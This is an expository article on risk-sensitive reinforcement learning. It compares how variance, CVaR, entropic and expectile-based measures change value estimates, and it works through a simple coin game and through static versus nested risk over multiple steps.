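# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning: keeping estimates of value separate from measures of risk

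## What do a value estimate and a risk measure each tell an agent?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, such as a program or a robot, can learn from rewards how to act. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. Both outcomes can be random, so the same action in the same state can lead to different rewards and different new states. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives each available action a probability in each state. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

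Since rewards may come late, the quantity of interest is the return, the total reward from a given moment on. Most methods discount it, which means that they multiply each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

When γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even if the task never ends. In a task that is sure to end, γ can be 1, and all the arithmetic below uses that value.

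The return is random, so an agent cannot know it when choosing an action. Most standard reinforcement learning methods keep only the average of its distribution. The plain value of a state is the expected return from that state under the policy the agent follows, with no adjustment for risk. The plain value of an action is the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards.

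In a small coin game, an agent chooses once among three options. A pays 15 for sure. B pays 40 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. C pays 80 if the coin lands heads twice in a row and nothing otherwise. Their values, meaning their expected payoffs, are 15, 20 and 20.

### How an agent learns the plain value

The return from now on is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation for the plain value v:

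v(s) = E[ R + γ v(S′) | s ]

Here S′ is the next state, and the average covers both the policy's choices and the environment's randomness. In option C, the state after a first head is worth half of 80, which is 40, and the state after a first tail is worth 0. Before the first flip, C is therefore worth half of 40, which is 20.

An agent that knew all the odds could solve these equations directly. An agent that does not know them has to learn from experience, and temporal-difference (TD) learning is a standard way to do so. Sutton gave the first formal results on it in 1988, presenting it as a family of methods for prediction. Conventional methods learn from the gap between a prediction and the final outcome, whereas TD methods learn from the gap between one prediction and the next. The simplest rule is

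V(s) ← V(s) + α [ R + γ V(S′) − V(s) ]

where V is the agent's current estimate of v and α is a small step size. The quantity in brackets is the TD error: the reward received, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value predicted before.

The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the rule with a drive home. On leaving the highway, 20 minutes into the trip, the driver expects 15 minutes more. Ten minutes later, the car is stuck behind a truck and the driver expects another 10 minutes. The TD error is 10 + 10 − 15, or 5 minutes, and the driver can raise the earlier estimate at once. A method that uses the actual return can't update that estimate until the driver arrives, when the error turns out to be 8 minutes.

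If the estimate is right, so that V equals v in every state, the average TD error from a state s is E[R + γv(S′) | s] − v(s), which is zero by the Bellman equation. Individual errors can still be nonzero. An agent that always plays B and correctly predicts 20 sees an error of +20 or −20 every time, and these average to zero. With C, the first flip gives an error of +20 or −20, and a second flip, if it comes, gives +40 or −40. With a fixed step size, these errors keep the estimate fluctuating around the right value, and it settles only if the steps shrink. Conversely, if the average error is zero in every state, V satisfies the Bellman equation, whose only solution is the plain value v.

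The cancellation holds on average across the actions the policy takes in a state, but not for each action separately. As *Subjective functions* (2025) sets out, an action's expected TD error is its advantage, which is its value minus the state's value. If an agent plays A and B half the time each, the state's value is 17.5, so each play of A gives an error of −2.5 and plays of B give an average error of +2.5.

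The size of the errors carries information about risk, since B keeps producing large errors indefinitely while A, played alone, produces none. But the rule stores only the value at which positive and negative errors balance, not how large they are.

### What the agent earns and what it could earn

The plain value describes the policy in use, which may be a poor one. The best expected return that any policy could reach is a different function, and it obeys a different equation:

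w(s) = max over a of E[ R + γ w(S′) | s, a ]

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) evaluates a given policy by replacing the maximum over actions, used to find the optimal value w, with an average over the actions that the policy takes. In a finite Markov decision process, at least one deterministic policy attains w from every state.

The two functions can differ greatly for a cautious agent. Suppose the agent always chooses A. Its estimate for the start of the game converges to 15, which exactly predicts its own return, and its TD errors are all zero. But the best expected return is 20, and the agent can't discover this by playing more because it never flips the coin.

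Storing a value for each action helps only partly. If the agent has tried B often enough, it can accurately estimate B's value as 20 while still choosing A. But in longer tasks, an action's ordinary value assumes that the agent takes that action once and then returns to its current policy. If a risky first step leads to a high return only when a second risky step follows, the first step will get a low value under a policy that never takes the second.

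An agent can behave cautiously without being averse to risk. In cliff walking, a standard grid exercise, each step gives a reward of −1, a step off the cliff gives −100, and the agent picks a random action one time in ten. Sarsa learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random actions, and settles on a longer path away from the edge. Q-learning uses the maximum value over next actions in its update, so it learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and it collects less reward while the agent still makes random moves. Both algorithms estimate only expected return, and the longer path has the higher expected return for an agent that sometimes acts at random.

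### Putting a number on risk

Two policies with the same expected return can carry very different risks for whoever bears the result. *Safe RL* (Petrik, 2023) gives the example of a farm choosing a pesticide policy, where one episode lasts a year and a failed crop can be catastrophic. Three policies each have an expected profit of $1,000 for the season, but one keeps the profit close to that figure, while the other two produce profits that vary widely between gains and losses. An agent that maximises expected return would rank all three equally.

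A risk measure gives an agent information about outcomes that their average leaves out. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, define it as a rule that maps the distribution of outcomes to a real number. Sign conventions differ between papers. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) defines a measure for which lower is better, then ranks options by its negative and uses the same name for both. For rewards, the more natural convention is that a higher CVaR or entropic value is better, whereas a higher variance just means a wider spread.

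**Variance** is the average squared distance of the outcome from its mean:

Var(X) = E[ (X − E[X])² ]

Variance is easy to compute but has two awkward features. It penalises good surprises, as Petrik notes. Raising the prize in C from 80 to 800 can only help the agent, but it increases the variance from 1,200 to 120,000. Changing the units also rescales the variance differently from the mean, which matters when the two are combined. The mean-variance criterion in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) is half the variance minus the mean, with lower scores better. If the coin game's payoffs are measured in cents, A scores −15 and B scores 180, so A ranks higher. Measuring the same payoffs in dollars reverses the ranking, with A at −0.15 and B at −0.18.

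**Conditional value at risk**, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst given fraction τ of outcomes:

CVaR(X) = max over z of { z − (1/τ) · E[ max(z − X, 0) ] }

At τ = 1 it equals the mean, and as τ falls towards 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. For B at τ = 0.8, the worst 80% of cases are all the tails (50%) and enough heads to fill the other 30%. Their average is (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 40) / 0.8 = 15, and the formula gives the same answer at z = 40.

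Many texts define CVaR more simply, as the mean of the outcomes at or below the relevant quantile (the value at risk, or VaR). *Regret Bounds for Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures* (2023) credits Acerbi and Tasche with showing that the two definitions agree for continuous distributions. They disagree for coins. The 80% quantile of B is 40, and every outcome is at or below 40, so the simpler definition gives the plain mean of 20. Petrik objects to using VaR itself because it does not reflect outcomes beyond the cut-off. He plots two distributions that have the same VaR of −8.2 at the 20% level but very different tails below it.

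**The entropic risk measure** is the certainty equivalent under an exponential utility function, that is, the sure amount that an agent with such a utility holds to be as good as the gamble:

Ent(X) = (1/λ) · ln E[ e^(λX) ]

*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) traces the use of the entropic risk measure in Markov decision processes to Howard and Matheson in 1972. The coefficient λ sets the agent's attitude to risk. With λ = −0.05, the exponential e^(λx) turns option B's outcomes of 0 and 40 into 1 and 0.135. Their average is 0.568, and a sure payment of about 11.3 transforms to the same number.

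For small λ, the measure is close to the mean plus (λ/2) times the variance. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) derives this expansion with the factor of one half, which some papers omit. The approximation can be poor when λ is further from 0. At λ = −0.005, the approximate value of C is 17, close to the exact 17.2. At λ = −0.05, the approximate value is −10, although C's return cannot be less than 0 and its exact entropic value is about 5.6.

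*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) describes three attitudes to risk. A risk-neutral agent takes the option with the highest expected reward, a risk-averse agent accepts a lower expected reward for more certainty, and a risk-seeking agent prefers a less certain option that might give a high reward. In the entropic measure, a negative λ represents risk aversion and a positive λ represents risk seeking, and the measure approaches the mean as λ approaches 0. CVaR over the worst outcomes can represent risk aversion or, at τ = 1, risk neutrality. Variance alone doesn't represent any of these attitudes until someone chooses how to weigh it against expected reward.

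### The coin game in numbers

| Option | Payment | Expected return | Variance | CVaR, worst 80% | Entropic value, λ = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 for sure | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 40 on one head, otherwise 0 | 20 | 400 | 15 | about 11.3 |
| C | 80 on two heads in a row, otherwise 0 | 20 | 1,200 | 5 | about 5.6 |

A risk-neutral agent rejects A and has no preference between B and C. An agent that ranks by CVaR at this level rejects C and has no preference between A and B. A and B tie only at 80%; any larger fraction favours B, and any smaller one favours A. At 50% or below, B and C both score 0. The entropic agent chooses A, but with a milder coefficient, between about −0.026 and 0, it would choose B. With λ = +0.05, the entropic values of A, B and C become 15, about 28.7 and about 53.3, so the agent chooses C.

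So knowing that an agent is risk-averse is not enough to predict what it will do, even in a game this small. Its choice also depends on the risk measure and the measure's setting, and some settings have consequences that a designer might not expect. At λ = −0.05, the entropic value of C cannot exceed 5.8, however large the prize, because C has a 75% chance of paying nothing. Petrik considers the entropic measure often impractical, partly because how cautious it makes an agent depends on the currency of the rewards. CVaR does not have this problem, since doubling every payment simply doubles the CVaR.

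The odds here are known, so the only risk is outcome risk, the randomness in the world that remains however much the agent learns. Each measure applies once, to the whole gamble. In a task with many steps, an agent could instead apply the measure at every step, which can give different results.

After playing B a thousand times, an agent could store its entropic value, 11.3, and then choose whichever option has the largest stored number. Many methods do something like this, often by altering the TD error itself. The agent needs only one number per option, but a sure payment of 11.3 would produce the same entry, so nobody can recover B's average payment of 20 from that entry alone. Measured against 11.3, the ordinary TD error would average +8.7 for as long as the agent kept playing. Alternatively, the agent could store the average of 20 and a separate measure of risk, such as a variance of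 400 or a CVaR of 15. It would then have to learn two numbers and would need a rule for weighing them whenever it chose, but changing that rule would not change the forecast of 20.

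## What does a value estimate become when risk is built into it?

A designer who wants one stored number to reflect both average return and risk has to apply a nonlinear function somewhere in the calculation. The function can act on the whole return, each reward, the TD error, or the scale in which the agent stores its values. Depending on that choice, Option B, a coin flip with an average payment of 20, can be stored as 13.2, 11.3, 10 or 8.9.

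### Bending the whole return

Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) maximised the certainty equivalent of the return for a decision maker with constant risk sensitivity, which means an exponential utility function. For tasks of fixed length, the paper used value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. For tasks that never end, it developed a form of policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy.

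The exponential suits tasks with many steps because e^(λ(x+y)) equals e^(λx) times e^(λy). A reward that the agent has already received factors out, so it doesn't change how the agent ranks the gambles still ahead. This gives a recursion much like the ordinary Bellman equation. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: Near-Optimal Risk-Sample Tradeoff in Regret*, write it for tasks of fixed length without discounting:

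q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/λ) · ln E[ e^(λ v(S′)) | s, a ]

Here r is the reward, q is the entropic value of an action and v is the entropic value of the next state. The certainty equivalent replaces the average. In option C with λ = −0.05, an agent that has flipped a first head faces a coin flip between 80 and 0, which has an entropic value of about 13.5. Before the first flip, it faces a coin flip between 13.5 and 0, which is worth about 5.6. Applying the entropic measure once to the whole gamble also gives about 5.6.

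With discounting, this agreement no longer holds. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ before the utility curve is applied, and the curve is nearly straight over a small range, so the agent is less averse to distant risks than to near ones. Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) shows that under exponential utility, the best policies for an endless task need not be stationary, meaning that the best action in a state can depend on how much time has passed.

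The entropic value is also a kind of worst-case forecast. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) uses a known duality in which an imaginary adversary changes the odds to hurt the agent but is penalized for doing so. For negative λ, the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the changed odds are from the true ones, divided by the size of λ. The entropic value is the lowest total of expected return and penalty that the adversary can reach. For B at λ = −0.05, the adversary does best by making heads come up about 12% of the time. The expected payment is then about 4.8 and the penalty about 6.6, which before rounding add up to B's entropic value of about 11.3.

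### Learning exponential values from samples

The recursion assumes that the agent knows the odds. An agent that sees one outcome at a time has to average the exponentials first and then take the logarithm. If it applied the formula to each outcome separately, the logarithm would undo the exponential and return the payment itself, and averaging those 0s and 40s would give B's plain mean of 20.

One way to do this is to store z = e^(λq), which obeys the exponential Bellman equation:

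z(s, a) = e^(λ r(s, a)) · E[ z(S′) | s, a ]

This equation has no logarithm, so a single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of its right-hand side. But it multiplies where the ordinary equation adds, and the products can quickly become too large or too small for a computer to represent.

*Beyond Exponential Utility Functions*, by Gosavi, Das and Murray, reports that the computer overflows within a few iterations on a task with two states and two actions. One transition has a reward of 68, so with a coefficient of 0.3 its factor is e^20.4, or about 724 million, and the algorithm repeatedly multiplies by such factors. This exponent has the risk-seeking sign, although the paper's argument is about risk-averse learning. With the risk-averse sign, the same reward gives a factor of about 1.4 billionths, so the stored values would shrink towards zero instead. They could still overflow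 for a risk-averse agent that receives large negative rewards, because the exponent would then be positive.

Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, ran into both problems in CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task. They trained a neural network to output z directly, with four settings of the risk coefficient. Negative coefficients made the values and gradients almost zero, while positive ones made them orders of magnitude larger than those of an ordinary value network. Only one setting led to an optimal policy. When they made the network output ln z instead, and rescaled and clipped its gradients, all four settings succeeded, although the training error still compared exponentials. CartPole is deterministic, so this result tests numerical stability rather than caution. To test caution, they used risky variants of simulated robot tasks, where they report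 that the method reliably learns risk-sensitive policies.

*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) proves that two algorithms converge on discounted tasks small enough for their values to be stored in a table. The first algorithm keeps two tables, one updated quickly to track the average exponential and the other updated more slowly towards the logarithm of that average. The second learns the exponential in a single table and takes the logarithm at the end, which makes it simpler to run but harder to analyse.

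Their example shows how much a risk-adjusted value can differ from a plain one. An agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or take an action that gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of dropping it into a state where it receives −10 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, those penalties add up to a discounted total of −100. The risky action has a plain value of 0.917 if the agent keeps taking it, but its risk-adjusted value is −47.59, so the risk-averse agent stays put. The risk-adjusted value assumes that the agent takes the risk only once and then stays put. The expected return for that behaviour is 0.1, which is the figure to compare with −47.59.

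Nearly all of the adjustment comes from the 1% chance of falling, which contributes 220 of the roughly 221 in the average inside the logarithm. Until the agent has fallen at least once, the risky action seems to give a reward of 1 at every step with no danger, and its stored value climbs towards 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Better arithmetic can't remove this problem. Fei and colleagues prove that regret, the total shortfall from the best policy during learning, has a lower bound that grows exponentially with the size of the risk coefficient and the length of the task. The bound applies to any algorithm whose regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, which is the usual standard.

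The algorithms of Thoppe and colleagues learn a nested value, in which the exponential utility is applied again at every step. Thoppe and colleagues equate this value with the expected exponential utility of the whole discounted return, but that claim seems too strong. Their equation raises the next state's average to the power γ, whereas the whole-return criterion takes the power first and then averages. In general, the two values agree only if nothing random happens after the first step, as in their example.

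When a task never ends and the designer cares about average cost per step, there is no discounting, and the exponential equation becomes an eigenvalue problem. Its solution is a set of values that the Bellman operation multiplies by a constant, and the logarithm of that constant is the risk-adjusted cost per step. Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, estimate the solution by repeatedly applying a sampled version of the operation and rescaling the result. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/ε² for an error of ε, with constants that depend on the task. They believe these are the first such guarantees for learning in this setting without a model, and they come more than fifty years after Howard and Matheson's work on exponential utility.

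### Bending each reward

An agent can avoid all this by applying a curve u to each reward and changing nothing else in the algorithm. Shen and colleagues use such a rule as a comparison. It is ordinary Q-learning with different rewards, so it learns plain values of the transformed rewards.

However, curvature in each reward differs from risk in the return. Suppose u(0) = 0 and there is no discounting. A coin flip for ten payments of 1 and a guarantee of five payments of 1 both have a value of 5 · u(1), so the agent has no preference between them, although only the first is a gamble. With a square-root curve, the same agent prefers four sure payments of 10, worth about 12.6 on its scale, to one sure payment of 100, worth 10, although neither option involves any risk. The two approaches coincide in the coin game only because each option there makes at most one payment.

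### Bending the TD error

In 2002 Mihatsch and Neuneier left the rewards and the return alone and changed how the agent responds to surprises. In their rule, which Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, restate, positive and negative TD errors have different weights:

V(s) ← V(s) + α (1 − κ) δ, if the TD error δ is positive

V(s) ← V(s) + α (1 + κ) δ, if δ is negative

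The parameter κ lies between −1 and 1. At κ = 0 the method is ordinary TD learning. A positive κ makes the agent cautious, because negative TD errors lower the estimate more than equally large positive ones raise it. The method uses no exponentials, and Mihatsch and Neuneier proved that risk-sensitive versions of several standard algorithms converge under the usual conditions.

To see what the estimate converges to, take an action that yields a random payment X and ends the task. The estimate m stops drifting when the weighted errors balance:

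(1 − κ) · E[ max(X − m, 0) ] = (1 + κ) · E[ max(m − X, 0) ]

Dividing both sides by 2 gives weights of (1 − κ)/2 and (1 + κ)/2, which add up to 1. Statisticians call the m that solves this equation the expectile of X at level (1 − κ)/2. The mean is the expectile at level one half. At κ = 0.5 the level is one quarter, and a shortfall counts three times as much as a gain of the same size.

At κ = 0.5, the estimate for B balances at 10. A head produces an error of +30, which the rule multiplies by 0.5, and a tail produces an error of −10, which it multiplies by 1.5, so the weighted errors are +15 and −15. The estimate for A is still 15, so the agent chooses A. In general, the estimate for B is 20(1 − κ), which equals the estimate for A at κ = 0.25.

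As with the entropic value, this value doesn't determine the mean. A sure payment of 10 and a 25% chance of 100 also have a value of 10, although their means are 10 and 25.

Rearranging the balance equation shows what the agent subtracts from the mean:

m = E[X] − κ · E|X − m|

The penalty is κ times the average distance between the payment and the expectile. For B this is 0.5 × 20, or 10. For a normally distributed payment at κ = 0.5, the expectile is the mean minus about 0.44 standard deviations, while the entropic measure subtracts a multiple of the variance. The difference matters when the units change, because doubling every payment doubles the expectile but not the entropic measure. An agent that uses the expectile therefore makes the same choices in any currency.

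Geibel and Wysotzki, who preferred to estimate risk separately, objected that the effect of κ on the value function has no explicit form. The expectile result only partly resolves this objection. It gives κ an exact meaning for a single step, and it gives an explicit formula for a gamble with two outcomes. For most other distributions, m stays on both sides of the equation and has to be found numerically. In a longer task, X includes the next state's own adjusted value, so κ acts again at each step. The formula also doesn't show which κ would keep the chance of a disaster below, say, 1%.

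### A general rule, and the odds it implies

Shen and colleagues generalised the idea by passing the TD error through any suitable increasing function u:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ u(δ) − x₀ ]

Here δ is the Q-learning error, computed with the best action in the next state, and x₀ is a constant called the acceptance level. If X is the reward plus the discounted value of that action, the stored number converges to the m that satisfies E[u(X − m)] = x₀. Mihatsch and Neuneier's weights are the case where x₀ = 0 and u consists of two straight lines that meet at zero.

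The convergence proof requires that u reach the level x₀ somewhere and that its slope stay between two positive bounds. Mihatsch and Neuneier's function, with slopes of 1 − κ and 1 + κ, meets both conditions when κ is strictly between −1 and 1. At κ = 1, positive errors would have no effect, so the estimate could fall but never rise, even if it started too low. The proof also requires that, for every state and action, the sum of the learning rates be infinite and the sum of their squares finite. The agent therefore has to keep trying every action in every state, including the ones it has learned to avoid.

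An exponential u violates the slope condition, so Shen and colleagues truncate it. With u(x) = (e^(λx) − 1)/λ and x₀ = 0, the balance point is exactly the entropic value. Their printed expansion of that value for small λ omits the factor of one half on the variance term. For B at λ = −0.005, the exact entropic value is 19.0. The mean plus half of λ times the variance also gives 19.0, while the printed expansion gives 18.

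Applying a nonlinear function to the TD error has the same effect as changing the odds. Shen and colleagues define the subjective probability of the better of two outcomes as the probability that would make the stored value an ordinary average. At κ = 0.5, B's stored value is 10, which would be its average if heads came up 25% of the time. Raising the prize from 40 to 400 leaves this probability at 25%. Under the entropic measure at λ = −0.05, the same change lowers it from 28% to about 3.5%, because B's entropic value hardly rises as the prize grows.

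Other functions overweight some probabilities and underweight others. One of the paper's examples is convex for positive errors and concave for negative ones. For a gamble between 1 and −1, it treats a 10% chance of winning as about 19% and a 90% chance as about 68%. People show a similar pattern, and one of the paper's aims was to model human choices.

Delétang and colleagues replace the two fixed weights with a smooth one that depends on the size of the error:

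V(s) ← V(s) + 2α · δ / (1 + e^(−βδ))

The coefficient β plays the role of λ. Apart from α, the multiplier on δ lies between 0 and 2, so one surprising outcome can't cause an exponentially large update. If the target is normally distributed, the estimate settles exactly at the entropic value, which is the mean plus β/2 times the variance. The proof pairs each positive error with the negative error of the same size. At the entropic value, the ratio between their probabilities exactly offsets the ratio between their weights for every size of error.

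The match depends on the payoffs being normally distributed. In a test by Delétang and colleagues, with 4,000 samples per run, the estimates settled around the right values for normal data and the wrong values for uniform data, although they still rose with β. The rule is also inaccurate for coin flips. At β = −0.05 it gives B a value of about 8.9, well below the true entropic value of 11.3. Delétang and colleagues present their rule as filling a gap, since they hold that no sample-by-sample rule can estimate the entropic value for general distributions. The truncated exponential rule of Shen and colleagues seems to do so when payoffs are bounded, though its updates can be much larger.

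### Bending the scale of stored values

A designer can also make an agent cautious without meaning to. Scores differ enormously in size between Atari games, which makes it hard to train one kind of neural network on all of them, so earlier agents clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. In 2018, Pohlen and colleagues proposed keeping the full rewards and compressing the values instead. Their agent stores h(value), where h grows roughly like a square root. To update, it converts the next state's stored number back to the ordinary scale, discounts it, adds the reward, applies h to the sum and moves the stored estimate towards the result. In a deterministic environment, the stored numbers convert back to the correct values.

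In a random environment they generally don't, because the agent now averages square roots. With a pure square-root scale, B pays √40 or 0, which averages 3.16, and squaring that gives 10. B has the same value at κ = 0.5, but here the change that produced it had nothing to do with risk. The actual function, √(x + 1) − 1 + 0.01x for positive x, is milder and gives B a value of about 13.2, which is still below A's 15, so the agent picks A.

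For negative values the function is mirrored, which reverses the agent's attitude to risk. The agent values a coin flip between losing 40 and losing nothing at −13.2, so it prefers the flip to a sure loss of 15, even though the flip loses 20 on average. Without anyone having chosen it, the agent has become risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses.

Van Seijen and colleagues faced the same problem in 2019 with a logarithmic scale, which they introduced to make lower discount factors usable. A logarithm curves more sharply than a square root. If the agent adds 1 to each value to keep the logarithm finite, its estimate for B is about 5.4.

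They corrected for this by splitting the update in two. The agent first converts its stored number back to the ordinary scale and moves it a small step towards the sampled target. It then converts the result to the logarithmic scale and moves the stored number towards that. Over a small enough step the curve is almost straight, so positive and negative errors cancel as they do in ordinary TD learning. The risk attitude therefore comes from the scale on which the agent averages, not from the scale on which it stores values, which is why Granados and Pacheco could store logarithms and still learn an entropic value. The same correction works for the square root. If the first step goes all the way to the target, B reads 10, as before. If it goes a tenth of the way, B reads about 19.5, and the reading approaches 20 as the step shrinks further.

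## Why does the adjustment depend on the number of steps?

In a task with many steps, a designer can apply a risk measure in two ways. Static risk applies the measure once, to the whole return as seen from the start. Nested risk, also called recursive, iterated or dynamic risk, applies it at every step, to the reward at that step plus the risk-adjusted value of the next state.

An agent that transforms its TD errors always ends up with nested risk. Under Mihatsch and Neuneier's weighted rule, the estimate for a state stops drifting when it equals the expectile of the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If ρ stands for taking the expectile, then

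V(s) = ρ( R₁ + γV(S₁) )

The estimate V(S₁) is itself the expectile of what follows it, and so is every later estimate:

V(s) = ρ( R₁ + γρ( R₂ + γρ( R₃ + … ) ) )

If ρ were the ordinary average, the nested averages would reduce to the expected return. Nested expectiles don't combine this way. The rule can't apply ρ to the whole return because each update uses only one reward and one stored number for the next state. Replacing the two weights with another increasing function changes ρ but not the nesting.

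### Two flips or one draw

Option C in the coin game pays 80 for two heads in a row. At κ = 0.5, the expectile of a fair coin flip between a prize and nothing is a quarter of the prize. After a first head, C is therefore worth 20, and before the first flip it is worth a quarter of that, or 5.

Now suppose that a wheel settles the same lottery in one spin, paying 80 with probability 1/4. The weighted errors balance when 0.5 × ¼ × (80 − m) equals 1.5 × ¾ × m, which gives m = 8. The payments and their probabilities are unchanged, so the expected return is still 20. The agent values the two-flip version at 5, which is 3 lower, only because it revalues its position after the first flip.

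The gap widens with more flips. If the prize for n heads in a row is 20 × 2ⁿ, the expected return is always 20, but the nested value is 20/2ⁿ.

| Heads needed | Prize | Expected return | Value with one flip per step | Value with a single draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 160 | 20 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 640 | 20 | 0.63 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 20,480 | 20 | 0.02 | 6.7 |

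The single-draw values fall as the prize becomes rarer because the lottery gets riskier, but they never drop below 6.67. The rest of the fall comes from nesting. At κ = 0.5, the agent values each flip as if heads came up 25% of the time, so it gives ten heads in a row a probability of about one in a million instead of one in 1,024. In a single draw, the same κ reduces the probability of winning by at most a factor of three.

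Even a small κ compounds over n flips, giving a nested value of 20(1 − κ)ⁿ. At κ = 0.1, the agent values one flip at 18 and prefers it to A's sure 15, but it values the three-flip version at 14.6 and turns it down. Every version of the lottery would be worth more than 16 if it were settled in a single draw.

The same thing happens when rewards add up along the way. Suppose the agent can either play B ten times or take A ten times, for a sure total of 150. The nested value of ten rounds of B is 10 × 10 = 100, so at κ = 0.5 the agent takes A. But good and bad rounds partly cancel, so the chance of ending up with less than 150 from B is only about 17%. The expectile of B's total is about 172, so an agent with the same κ that uses static risk would play B. The penalty grows in proportion to the number of rounds under nested risk, but only roughly with the square root of that number under static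 risk.

Only steps with random outcomes add to the adjustment. In a noisy environment, the length of a time step also matters. Suppose that normally distributed noise accumulates in the return, and a designer divides the same stretch of time into four times as many steps. Each step then has half the standard deviation and half the penalty, but there are four times as many penalties, so the total doubles. A κ tuned for a robot acting ten times a second would make the same robot more cautious at forty times a second.

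### When the number of steps doesn't matter

Static and nested risk agree when the risk measure has the tower property, which for a payment X and some information Y that arrives before it is

ρ(X) = ρ( ρ(X | Y) )

In words, the agent can value the remaining gamble from each situation it might reach partway, then value the gamble over those situations, and get the same answer as if it had valued the whole gamble at once. The expectation has this property, which is one reason the ordinary Bellman equation works.

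The entropic measure has it too, because the logarithm from the inner step cancels the exponential in the outer one:

Ent( Ent(X | Y) ) = (1/λ) · ln E[ E[ e^(λX) | Y ] ] = (1/λ) · ln E[ e^(λX) ] = Ent(X)

C's entropic value at λ = −0.05 is therefore about 5.6 either way.

A square-root utility also passes this test, since it gives C a certainty equivalent of 5 whether the agent sees two flips or one draw. But its valuations depend on what the agent has already earned. An agent with nothing values B at 10, while one that already holds 100 values it at about 19, so the agent would have to keep track of its past rewards. The entropic measure avoids this because adding a sure amount to the return changes its value by exactly that amount, a property called translation invariance. Petrik adds a third requirement, law invariance, which means that the measure depends only on the distribution of the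 return. Only the entropic family meets all three, with the mean and the worst case as its two limits.

A drawback of the entropic measure is that an agent using it values ten independent rounds of B at ten times 11.3, or 113, however the game divides the rounds into steps, and therefore prefers the sure 150. So a strong aversion to repeated gambles doesn't always come from nesting.

CVaR doesn't have the tower property, and the coin game shows that nested CVaR can be higher or lower than static CVaR. Over the worst 80% of outcomes, C's static CVaR is 5. With nested CVaR over two flips, C is worth 0.3 × 80 / 0.8 = 30 after a first head and 0.3 × 30 / 0.8 = 11.25 at the start. Nesting makes the agent bolder here because it gives each head a weight of 37.5%, and therefore two heads a weight of about 14%, whereas static CVaR gives the prize a weight of about 6%.

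With discounting, the entropic measure needs a correction at each step to keep its static and nested values equal. Petrik gives the exact rule, which in the notation used here is

Ent_λ(γX) = γ · Ent_λγ(X)

where the subscript is the risk coefficient. To recover the static value, the agent must therefore use λ at the first step, λγ at the next and λγᵗ after t steps. Suppose γ is 0.9 and C's prize arrives one step after the first flip. The static entropic value is then 5.57. An agent that uses λ = −0.05 at both steps gets 5.17, while one that uses −0.045 at the later step gets 5.57 again. With this schedule, some best policy is deterministic and needs only the current state and the time.

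### A plan that the agent abandons

An agent could try to avoid nesting by learning the whole distribution of returns and reapplying CVaR to it in each state, but assessments made at different times can then conflict. In *Time consistency and risk averse dynamic decision models*, Rudloff, Street and Valladão call a policy time consistent if the agent will carry out the decisions it plans for later. An agent that reapplies CVaR in each state can abandon its earlier plans.

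Gagne and Dayan show this with a small decision tree. At the start, the agent can go left for a sure loss of 4, or right for a 90% chance of winning 2 and a 10% chance of reaching a second choice. At the second choice, one action pays 0 for sure, and the other is a gamble with a 90% chance of winning 1 and a 10% chance of losing 2.

The agent ranks its options by CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes. At the start, the worst 10% consists of the cases where the agent reaches the second choice, so CVaR averages over everything that can happen there. A plan to gamble scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2, or 0.7, while a plan to take the sure payment scores 0. The agent therefore goes right and plans to gamble. But if it reaches the second choice, it applies CVaR again to the outcomes that remain. The worst 10% of the gamble is now the loss of 2, so the gamble scores −2 while the sure payment still scores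 0, and the agent abandons its plan.

The agent's 10% setting hasn't changed, but 10% of what can happen from the second choice is only 1% of what could happen from the start. A precommitted agent avoids the conflict by adjusting the fraction as it goes. After the unlucky first step, it raises the fraction from 10% to 100%, so it judges the second choice by its plain average and takes the gamble, as planned.

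A nested agent is also consistent. It plans from the start to take the sure payment at the second choice, so it values that choice at 0. But nesting causes a problem when Gagne and Dayan add a remote danger. Whatever the agent does at the second choice, it now has a 10% chance of facing two more chance events in a row. Each has a 10% chance of going wrong, and the agent loses 5 if both do. The probability of this loss is 1 in 1,000 from the second choice and 1 in 10,000 from the start.

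At each of the four stages, the worst 10% is exactly the branch that leads towards the loss. The nested value of going right is therefore −5, as if the loss were certain, so the agent takes the sure loss of 4 instead. But going right has an expected return of about 1.8, and its static CVaR at 10% is about 0.6 if the agent plans to gamble, so even a quite cautious agent using static CVaR would go right.

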